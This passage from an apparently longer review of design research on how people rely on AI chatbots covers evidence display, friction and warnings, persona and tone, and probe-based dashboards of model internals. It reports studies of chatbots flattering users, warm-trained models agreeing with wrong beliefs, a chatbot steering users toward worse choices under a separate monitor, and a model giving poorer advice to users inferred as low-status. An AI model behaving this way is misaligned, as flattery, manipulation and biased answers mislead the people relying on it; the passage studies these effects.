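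A simpler reason may be that PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers, while the reliance score measured changes to a separate draft. Someone who saw an unsupported claim flagged in the chat still had to find and fix any related problem in the draft. The score also can't distinguish a person who accepted the draft without thinking from one who checked it and found it sound. Since nobody graded the final texts, the study doesn't show whether PaperTrail helped people make the right edits. With 26 participants, it could also have missed a modest change in reliance.

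### Make the evidence quick to check

In the earlier example, an answer with a one in 20 chance of being wrong and an hour at stake justified up to three minutes of checking. Suppose the answer comes with eight links and the user needs a minute to search each page. If one page contains the supporting sentence, the user needs four and a half minutes on average to find it. If none does, the user needs eight minutes to find that out. Both searches take longer than the three minutes that checking is worth. A single link beside the claim cuts the search to a minute and a quoted passage cuts it to a few seconds, so either makes checking worthwhile.

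The most useful rule is therefore to show the supporting passage beside the claim. Software should copy the passage from the page, because a model writing it out can alter it, as Gemini did with a quotation from Radio France. Links can also include a few words from the target page so that a browser scrolls to the right place, as links in Google's overviews already do.

A quoted passage needs a publisher, a date and some surrounding text. Perplexity once based a serious statement about Tesla owners on a satirical column, which might have looked like good support if quoted alone. No study described here has compared showing passages with showing ordinary links. Every group in the experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues had the same documents, and PaperTrail's comparison group also saw passages, so the PaperTrail experiment tested only what finer matching added.

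A related rule is to remove language that invokes authority unless a link backs it up. Software could check that each link leads to the publisher named in the sentence, which would have caught Gemini's statements about CBC. This rule follows from the audits, but nobody has tested its effect on users.

PaperTrail directly tested marking unsupported claims, but only together with its other features. The marks must also be accurate. In the sample of 100 health statements that people rechecked, the classifier rejected 46, but people found support for 16 of those, so more than a third of its warnings would have been false alarms. The wording should be modest, such as "No supporting passage found", because a claim can be true even if the cited pages don't contain it.

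The case for showing few links is mixed. Long lists waste users' time, as when Perplexity gave 19 links below an answer that referred to only three. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, one link also raised trust as much as five did. But 58% of the people who saw five links checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of that difference may be accidental, since a mouse is more likely to cross one of five links than a single link. Until someone tests whether fewer links help people catch bad answers, a sensible compromise is to limit each claim to one or two links and remove any that the answer does not use.

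## Add warnings and deliberate friction

A supporting passage helps only the users who read it, and many people accept an answer before looking at anything else. Designers can try to prevent this by adding friction, a deliberate step that slows acceptance or requires thought.

Accepting an answer takes almost no effort, while checking it takes time. Each kind of friction changes this tradeoff in a different way. A warning makes the user think the answer is more likely to be wrong. A delay reduces the time saved by accepting the answer immediately, and the user may think about the question while waiting. If users must guess first, they do part of the work before seeing the model's answer and have something to compare it with. If the interface withholds the conclusion, users have to follow the argument to get an answer.

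None of these steps shows the user which answers are wrong. Friction can therefore easily make people accept less of everything, including good advice.

### Cognitive forcing

The idea of deliberate friction comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

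Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
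| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but did not improve overall performance. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. On a stricter measure that also required the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not reliably differ, so there was no sign that a 30-second wait worked better than a button.

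People found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more, but this depends on the measure. On the stricter measure, people who enjoy demanding thought improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong, and other people improved from 3% to 6%. On the measure that only required finding the right ingredient, both groups improved by about 20 points.

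Later studies often failed to find the benefit. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people used AI help to write answers based on a document. Those who had to write their own answer first used less of the AI's text, but its false statements still made their work worse. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

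Withholding part of an explanation has also had disappointing results. In two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, where a full explanation makes the answer easy to check, hiding part of it removes useful evidence.

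### A disclaimer, highlighting and an implied answer

Bo and colleagues compared three kinds of friction for a language model. They randomly assigned 400 people to four groups. Each person answered two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers supplied good and bad advice equally often.

The control group saw ordinary advice. For the second group, every answer ended with the same disclaimer, which reminded people to "verify this information" and said that the model might not know their full situation. The third group saw uncertain words highlighted, in red if the model had given the token a probability below about 37% and in pink if between about 37% and 61%. The last group saw advice that only implied an answer. It gave reasons for an option on the logic questions without naming the option,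 and it left out the final calculation on the jars.

These are the results for the logic questions, using the two reliance rates and the ratio defined earlier:

| | Relative reliance on the model | Relative self-reliance | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 (reliable) |
| Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 (reliable) | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 0.58 | 0.63 (reliable) | 1.54 |

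"Reliable" means a statistically significant difference from the control group. Highlighting and implied answers helped people reject bad advice. They also seemed to make people reject more good advice, though that increase could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio.

For the jars, these figures use the middle of the researchers' three cut-offs, which counts a move of more than half the distance towards the advice as reliance:

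| | Relative reliance on the model | Relative self-reliance | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| Disclaimer | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| Highlighting | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.37 |
| Implied answer | 0.45 | 0.55 (reliable) | 1.01 |

No design improved the ratio at any of the three cut-offs. When the answer was implied, people followed good and bad advice at the same rate, perhaps because many didn't bother to finish the calculation. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt almost completely the advice that was good (0.30, compared with 0.47 in the control group).

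The evidence for the disclaimer's success comes from two logic questions. Across both tasks and all the cut-offs, the researchers made 36 comparisons with the control group. If no design had an effect, about two of these would still look reliable by chance. Eight did, and the disclaimer's improvement in the ratio was the weakest of them. People's final accuracy did not reliably differ between the groups on either task. The disclaimer's result is a good reason to test it on more questions, but it doesn't show that disclaimers generally work.

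Relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group did. People took longer with highlighting and longest with implied answers, at nearly twice the control group's relative time on the jars. All three designs made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

Friction did not reliably make people doubt their mistakes. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly. Within the individual groups, this difference was reliable only for highlighting. The disclaimer had a better effect on people who followed the advice, since their confidence rose less when the advice was bad. Designers who add highlighting should therefore measure confidence as well as reliance, because users who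 consider the marks and still choose wrongly may be less likely to check again.

### When warnings become routine

Each person in the disclaimer group saw the warning only four times. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see it thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that its effect may not last. If a model is right 90% of the time and every answer carries the same warning, nine out of ten warnings will appear on correct answers. Users could reasonably conclude that the warning doesn't help them spot wrong answers.

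Most of the evidence on how people respond to warnings comes from computer security. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reviews this research and reports that most quantitative studies have found that people dismiss security and privacy notices more often than they should. Some researchers blame habituation, a declining response to a repeated signal, while others think that people misunderstand the warnings. The remedies differ, since changing a warning's appearance might reduce habituation but would not help someone who never understood the warning.

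Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which varied warning designs slowed habituation. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people ignored far fewer warnings when they appeared at a convenient moment rather than in the middle of another task. A chatbot could therefore warn users when they copy an answer into a document, instead of while they are reading the answer.

Evidence on habituation to chatbot disclaimers is much weaker. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages of advice with disclaimers in different places, or with none. Todkar interprets the results as a sign that people overlook familiar banners. But participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured that influence. The survey also didn't follow people over time. More usefully, some participants wrote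 that they took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more because of it.

The wording of a warning can matter too. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that stating an AI's reliability as a percentage risk of error protected people from its bias in a medical task better than stating it as a percentage accuracy. "Wrong on one in ten questions like this" may therefore be a better warning than "90% accurate", and either gives users more information than "AI can make mistakes".

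### Six frictions in a chat

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested friction in individual exchanges with a chatbot. Twenty-four people each wrote eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with each of six altered versions, then rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

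| What the chatbot did | Rise in ownership (on a scale of 1–5) | Cost or complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the prompt | 1.92 | Largest rise in frustration |
| Required the user's own draft answer first | 1.04 | Smallest rise in frustration |
| Showed its answer only while the user held down four keys | 1.00 | Users could not scroll properly |
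| Showed its answer for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | The text vanished before users had finished reading |
| Replied with one sentence per turn | 1.38 | About six prompts per task instead of two |
| Replied only with questions | 2.25 | Frustrating for users who wanted evidence |

The increases are relative to the ordinary chatbot, which scored 2.00. All six versions also increased workload and time. Participants took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the 20-word minimum. Every version took longer on average than writing without a chatbot, so users may have little reason to open a product that adds this much friction.

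Five of the six versions improved people's memory of what they had written, and the chatbot that only asked questions helped most. Requiring people to write a draft first did not reliably help, perhaps because the chatbot still supplied finished prose afterwards.

Some people satisfied the rules without doing the thinking. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the model's earlier replies. One participant described supplying "100 words to get back 50 words" as a poor trade. The study didn't measure whether people caught mistakes, because the topics required no factual research. It shows that friction can keep writers involved in their work, but not that it helps them judge a model's answers better.

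### When questions reduce checking

Some assistants ask clarifying questions before they answer. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that these questions discouraged users from checking the answers, even though responding to them takes effort and makes users think about what they want.

The 180 participants each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half received a recommendation immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Every participant saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each failed to meet one requirement. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally, then recommend an otherwise suitable lock that would arrive after the installation deadline. Participants could find each mistake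 by comparing the recommendation with a list of requirements on the same screen.

| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

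The questions raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Part of the rise was a real benefit, because the recommendations fitted participants' preferences better and participants asked for fewer preference-related changes. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph containing the mistake, acceptance was 66% with questions and 57% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

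A comparison within the group that answered questions provides stronger evidence of harm. People accepted 60% of answers when the mistake was about a subject the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was about something else. They seem to have treated the discussed subject as settled. The paragraphs on those subjects also matched their stated preferences, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from being asked and how much from getting a more personal answer.

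Complaints would not have revealed the problem, because only 17% of the people who answered questions agreed that doing so took extra effort, and the group's trust ratings did not reliably differ from those of people who had not been asked. After asking its questions, an assistant could list the requirements it had checked, but nobody has tested whether this would restore users' attention.

### Friction only when it is needed

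Selective friction interrupts the user only when there is a particular reason to. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) defines a version in which the user always sees the model's prediction, and a yellow flag appears if the model's uncertainty falls within a chosen range. This design relies on uncertainty estimates being well calibrated and on users having learned what the flag means.

It also needs a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. With signal Q from the earlier example, flagging the lower half of the answers would interrupt the user on 51 correct answers. With signal P, it would interrupt the user on 70 correct answers and leave 20 mistakes unflagged. Users might take the missing flag as a sign that those 20 answers were safe.

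Poonsiriwong and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for well-timed warnings, although they studied manipulation rather than low confidence. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for instance by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate model monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and displayed a warning that users could dismiss.

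With this warning, people followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% without any intervention. When they had to write a reply before continuing, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either of the other rates. The forced reply had no clear benefit, though the groups were too small to show that it did harm. No group saw a warning on every turn, so the experiment can't show that selective warnings work better than constant ones.

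An interface could also time warnings and pauses according to the user's trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people each solved 30 problems with AI advice and reported their trust after learning each correct answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Forced pauses when trust was high reduced overreliance, but pauses did not reduce underreliance. Showing users arguments against the AI's answer when their trust was high, and for it when their trust was low, reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

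Few products could use this method as it stands. Users rarely learn the correct answer straight away, and asking them to rate their trust after every reply would be tiresome. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not do so accurately enough.

Adding friction only when the stakes are high has the least direct evidence, because none of these experiments varied the stakes to compare friction on serious questions alone with friction on every question. The argument for it is that a mistake in a drug dose does more harm than one in a birthday poem.

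### By default or by choice

People are poor judges of when they need friction, which is a reason to turn it on by default. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If friction is optional, careful users may turn it on while those who accept everything the AI says leave it off.

But a pause also delays users who were about to make the right decision. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would lose ten minutes if each one came with a 30-second wait. Friction can also make people reject good advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that showing a second opinion beside every AI recommendation reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Letting people ask for a second opinion avoided that increase in some cases. Participants in the study by Chen and Gero also wanted to switch friction on and off,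 for example to get questions while forming an argument and direct help while editing.

The setting affects how much friction people will tolerate. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that doctors and lawyers may accept demanding steps, whereas consumers usually abandon products that impose them. Users who switch to a less careful product lose the protection that the friction was meant to provide.

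The evidence is too weak to justify friction on every answer. Friction by default makes most sense just before an action that is hard to undo, when the software can give a specific reason to stop. For example, when a lawyer exports a brief, the software could list the citations that nobody has opened and ask for a decision on each one. The lawyer could explore ideas without interruption and would know which cases to look up. This design still needs testing, since a hurried lawyer might open every link just to clear the list. The right amount of friction also depends on how often the product is wrong in practice.

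## Choose the persona, tone and form of the interface

A chatbot's name, manner and layout accompany every answer, unlike a warning or a pause, which affects only one moment. Designers often give chatbots human traits to make them pleasant to use, but these traits can also make a model seem more competent than it is.

### When a cue is evidence

A cue is evidence that an answer is right only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. A name such as "David", the word "I" and a friendly greeting appear equally often with both. A considerate manner may show that a human adviser has thought about the client's problem, but a developer can give a chatbot the same manner with a few lines of instructions.

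Agreement is harder to dismiss because it can be real evidence. Suppose a user's own answers are right 70% of the time, and a model agrees with 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. When the model agrees, the chance that the user is right is

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

If the model is sycophantic and also agrees with 80% of wrong answers, the chance that the user's answer is right is only 72%. The user hears "You're right" in both cases, but learns almost nothing from it in the second.

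### Humanlike design in different countries

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human traits to things. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with GPT-4o on its causes and effects.

In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with the model for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as humanlike and 75% as conscious. But when participants described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many more mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the model understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

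The second experiment had 400 participants in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied two groups of features:

- **Design characteristics.** The humanlike version had a local first name, a picture of a person, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The other version had a picture of a robot and a neutral, consistent style.
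- **Sociability.** The humanlike version expressed warmth and empathy, asked social questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

Each participant saw one of the four combinations. Both groups of features together raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and either group alone raised them by about 0.2. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence did not reliably change.

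To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them choose how many to send to the chatbot. The amount sent was tripled, and the chatbot decided how much to return. People sent the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the data were precise enough to rule out all but a small effect. However, they wrote more to the humanlike chatbot.

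The results differed by country. In Brazil, humanlike design raised self-reported trust, and people were more inclined to use the chatbot again and see it as a friend. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had the humanlike design characteristics without the added sociability. These findings are exploratory. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those comparisons would look reliable by chance. The results give companies good reason to test a persona in each country where they plan to use it, but they don't show which persona suits which country.

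The abstract also says that humanlike design made the chatbot seem more human in every country, but for the version with both groups of features, the increase was reliable only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. The trust game measured whether people expected the chatbot to share money, which may have little to do with whether they would accept its answer to a legal question.

### Photo, name and writing style

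Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed several features at once, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of a name. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) varied three cues separately. Its 1,256 participants, mostly Americans, asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings, then rated on a seven-point scale how humanlike it seemed.

| Cue | Machine-like version | Humanlike version | Rise in perceived humanlikeness |
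|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Distant and procedural | Friendly, with small talk | 0.29 |
| Picture | A computer | A photo of a person | 0.20 (borderline) |
| Name | "bot#156" | "David" | 0.01 |

None of the cues, alone or in combination, reliably changed trust in the adviser's competence or goodwill. The abstract's claim that anthropomorphism increases trust rests instead on a correlation. People who saw the adviser as more humanlike also trusted it more, whichever version they had used. Seeing it as humanlike may have made them trust it, or people who like chatbots may give high ratings on both measures.

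In these data, one extra point of perceived humanlikeness goes with about 0.2 points more trust in the adviser's competence. Even if the whole correlation were causal, the friendly style would raise that trust by only about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale.

In both studies, humanlike design made a chatbot seem more human, but neither found that it raised trust across all participants. Replacing the name "David" with a code would probably do little to protect users. First-person hedges made people agree with a search engine less often, so first-person speech does not always increase reliance. Designers should pay more attention to what the chatbot writes than to its name.

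### Attributing intelligence and attributing feelings

An interface can seem human by seeming intelligent or by seeming to have feelings, and these two beliefs relate differently to whether people take its advice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Half concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and half concerned experience, such as happiness and fear. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

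The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was right about as often as people's own first answers (62% against 63%). When the advice differed from their answer, people switched 58% of the time.

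People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice, while those who attributed more feelings to it took slightly less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that users may see an emotional system as biased or unpredictable, at least on factual questions. The relationship could be different for personal problems.

People who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take more of its advice.

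The researchers measured these beliefs without changing them, so the study can't show that believing ChatGPT was intelligent caused people to accept its advice. But the finding could explain why humanlike design had no overall effect on trust in the six-country experiment, where it didn't change ratings of intelligence.

### Agreement raises trust

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

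The 49% figure counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. For general requests for advice, that left a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies per model. Counting the other replies in different ways produced the same pattern, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how sycophancy affected 2,405 people. In one experiment, participants imagined being in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply from an AI. In another, 800 people discussed a real dispute from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. In both, the AI either endorsed or criticised the person's behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic AI, on scales of about seven points.

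| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's moral character | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People trusted the AI more when it took their side, even in the imagined disputes where most outsiders would have disagreed with it. Some called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "honest". The preprint reports that people praised its objectivity about as often as the critical chatbot's.

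The experiments can't show how much of the difference in trust came from flattery. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and there was no neutral version. Some of the difference may therefore reflect annoyance at a chatbot that condemned people whatever they had done, and a balanced adviser might have lost less trust.

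Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, humanlike tone made no reliable difference to how much sycophancy changed people's view of the dispute. People trusted a reply more when told that a person had written it, but it influenced their judgment no more than when they thought it came from an AI. An "AI-generated" label may therefore lower trust without reducing sycophancy's influence. The researchers suggest cues that make sycophancy visible to users, but they did not test any.

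Letting users choose the persona could make matters worse, since people prefer the AI that agrees with them. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used sliders to adjust eight of a chatbot's traits, including subservience. They saw it as more humanlike and reported trusting it more. But they were discussing stress, a nightmare and leading a team, so the study could not show whether the chatbot deserved the added trust.

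### Warmth can make a model less accurate

Training a model to sound warm can change what it says, though the experiments described so far mostly treat tone as separate from the quality of an answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

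The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. This is less than the 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract, but large for models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The size of the increase depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
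| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models correctly reject the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response".

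Retraining can itself make a model less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals, or more so, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, reduced the warm models' accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

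The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. A company that ran only those tests could release a friendlier version without noticing the new errors. Developers should therefore retest the model after any change of tone, using questions that include wrong guesses and expressions of distress.

The five models are now old, and a company could train for warmth while also rewarding accuracy. The study also didn't measure whether users trusted the warm models more. But together with the work on sycophancy, it suggests a serious risk that a model may become both more agreeable and less accurate, and that users may like it better.

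### What a single chat answer hides

Whatever the persona, the chat format can hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model answered the lawyer's question about the appeal deadline ten times, saying 30 days six times and 21 days four times. A chatbot shows only one of these answers, in fluent prose, so a lawyer who asks once gets no sign that the model was almost evenly split.

In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue against chatbots as the default form of AI. A page of search results displays several sources, but a chatbot selects what to include and presents it as a complete answer. It then often asks what the user would like to do next, which suggests that the previous answer is settled. To challenge that answer, users have to suspect that something is missing and know how to ask for it. They recommend more tools built for particular tasks.

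This argument rests on other people's research, and the paper does not test a chatbot against a specialised tool. Some of the faults are also not tied to the format, since a chatbot can list two possible deadlines and a specialised legal tool can show a single wrong one.

The best argument for chat is that people can use it without training. They can describe a problem in their own words and ask about anything they don't understand, whereas with a specialised tool they have to learn its menus, charts and vocabulary. Ghosh and colleagues accept that chat lowers these barriers, but worry that people who always receive a finished answer will lose the habit of comparing evidence.

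In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), twenty people used both a chatbot and a dashboard, a screen of charts and figures, to make four simulated factory decisions. The chatbot could make information easier to find, while the dashboard remained useful for getting an overview and checking results. Eighteen participants had studied computer science, so they probably found the dashboard easier to use than most people would. The researchers call the study exploratory and say the benefits may vary by task.

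Earlier experiments that Figliè and colleagues review also suggest that the best form depends on the task. In one, people made simple decisions more accurately with text queries and complex decisions more accurately with a visual interface. In another, a chatbot required more mental effort than a menu and left users less satisfied.

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, recommend keeping the conversation but showing answers from several personas side by side, each with its own perspective. They have not yet tested this with users. It could help with questions of opinion but mislead on questions of fact, because the personas usually come from the same model and can all repeat its mistake. Using models from several companies may not fully solve this, since Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues cite research in which models from different developers gave one of the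 same two answers when asked for a metaphor about time.

For factual work, a sensible design would let people ask in chat and check the answer in a structured display. The lawyer could type the question in ordinary words and get a table with the deadline, the rule that sets it and the date of that rule. If repeated runs produced a different deadline, the table could show that one too. The software could also leave the lawyer's guess of 30 days out of the question it sends to the model, so that the guess can't bias the answer. Nobody has tested this combination, and the extra runs would make each answer slower and more expensive.

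## Show users what happens inside the model

Even a display that lists several possible answers contains only what the model writes. To produce that text, the model computes activations, which are the internal numbers a neural network produces as it processes its input. A readout turns some of these numbers into something a person can read, such as a gauge, a warning or a sentence. Researchers have built several kinds of readout, but few have tested them with ordinary users.

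### Instruments for a chatbot

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argue that chatbots need instruments, like the fuel gauges in cars and the thermometers in ovens. Their proposal depends on the hypothesis, which they admit is controversial, that neural networks contain internal models of parts of the world that people can interpret. Their evidence includes a network trained only on transcripts of Othello games, in which researchers found a representation of the board.

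They expect two of these internal models to matter in almost every product. The User Model is the network's representation of the person it is talking to. ChatGPT addressed one Portuguese speaker as a man until she mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine forms. In English, the same assumption could shape ChatGPT's advice without showing in the grammar. The System Model is the network's representation of itself, which might include whether it is producing fiction or fact, something a lawyer reading a list of cases would want to know.

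Viégas and Wattenberg recommend plain dials, because a cartoon face would imply too much. They would also highlight sudden changes and show unstable readings. The display in a Tesla, for example, sometimes shows nearby cars jumping between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the car's picture of the road is imperfect. But some accurate readings may be better left out, since a programmer might not want to see a low estimate of their skill.

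The essay was speculative, and its authors had not run user studies or found a User Model or System Model in any large system. A revised version, *Dashboards for AI* (2025), cited research suggesting that a few important readings might be enough. It also suggested that shared instruments could lead to shared safety limits, as speedometers make speed limits practical.

### Reading and changing the User Model

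Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a dashboard for the User Model of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot. Viégas and Wattenberg were part of the team. The dashboard used linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a property from activations:

probability = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x values are the activations at one layer, the w values are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Each probe separated one category, such as "older adult", from the other categories of the same attribute.

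The examples were 13,900 synthetic conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The researchers added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained the probes on the activations at the end of that phrase. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on synthetic conversations not used in training.

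A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answers. To check for this, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes and used their weights to push the activations towards a chosen category. They then had GPT-4 match each answer in a pair to the setting that produced it, which it did correctly for 93% to 100% of the 30 questions for each attribute. In one case, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it stated that no direct flights were available.

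The dashboard showed the model's four guesses about the user beside the chat, each with a percentage. Users could set a guess to a value of their choice and get a new answer. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education matched what users said about themselves 78% of the time. Across all turns, the match rate averaged 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

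These percentages measure how often the model was right about the person, not how accurately the dashboard showed the model's guesses. One man's dashboard showed "female" while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The model's guess was wrong, but the dashboard seems to have reported it correctly, and the readout explained the bad advice.

Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after he set his status to low. Three people got longer or more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. One woman was sad to learn that "the settings to get a better answer" did not match her own profile.

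Discoveries like these lowered trust for a good reason. But ten participants linked their trust to whether the dashboard described them correctly, and a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly can still get a drug dose wrong. Participants on average strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.11 out of 7), although five found seeing them uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. The study did not measure whether the dashboard helped people accept good answers and reject bad ones.

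### From contrasting prompts to a trait score

Probes need thousands of labelled examples. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used a cheaper method to describe a chatbot's personality before anyone talks to it. Their interface is for people who write their own system prompt, the instructions that set a chatbot's behaviour before a conversation begins. It covers eight traits, including empathy, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait, the researchers built a vector, or list of numbers, in these steps:

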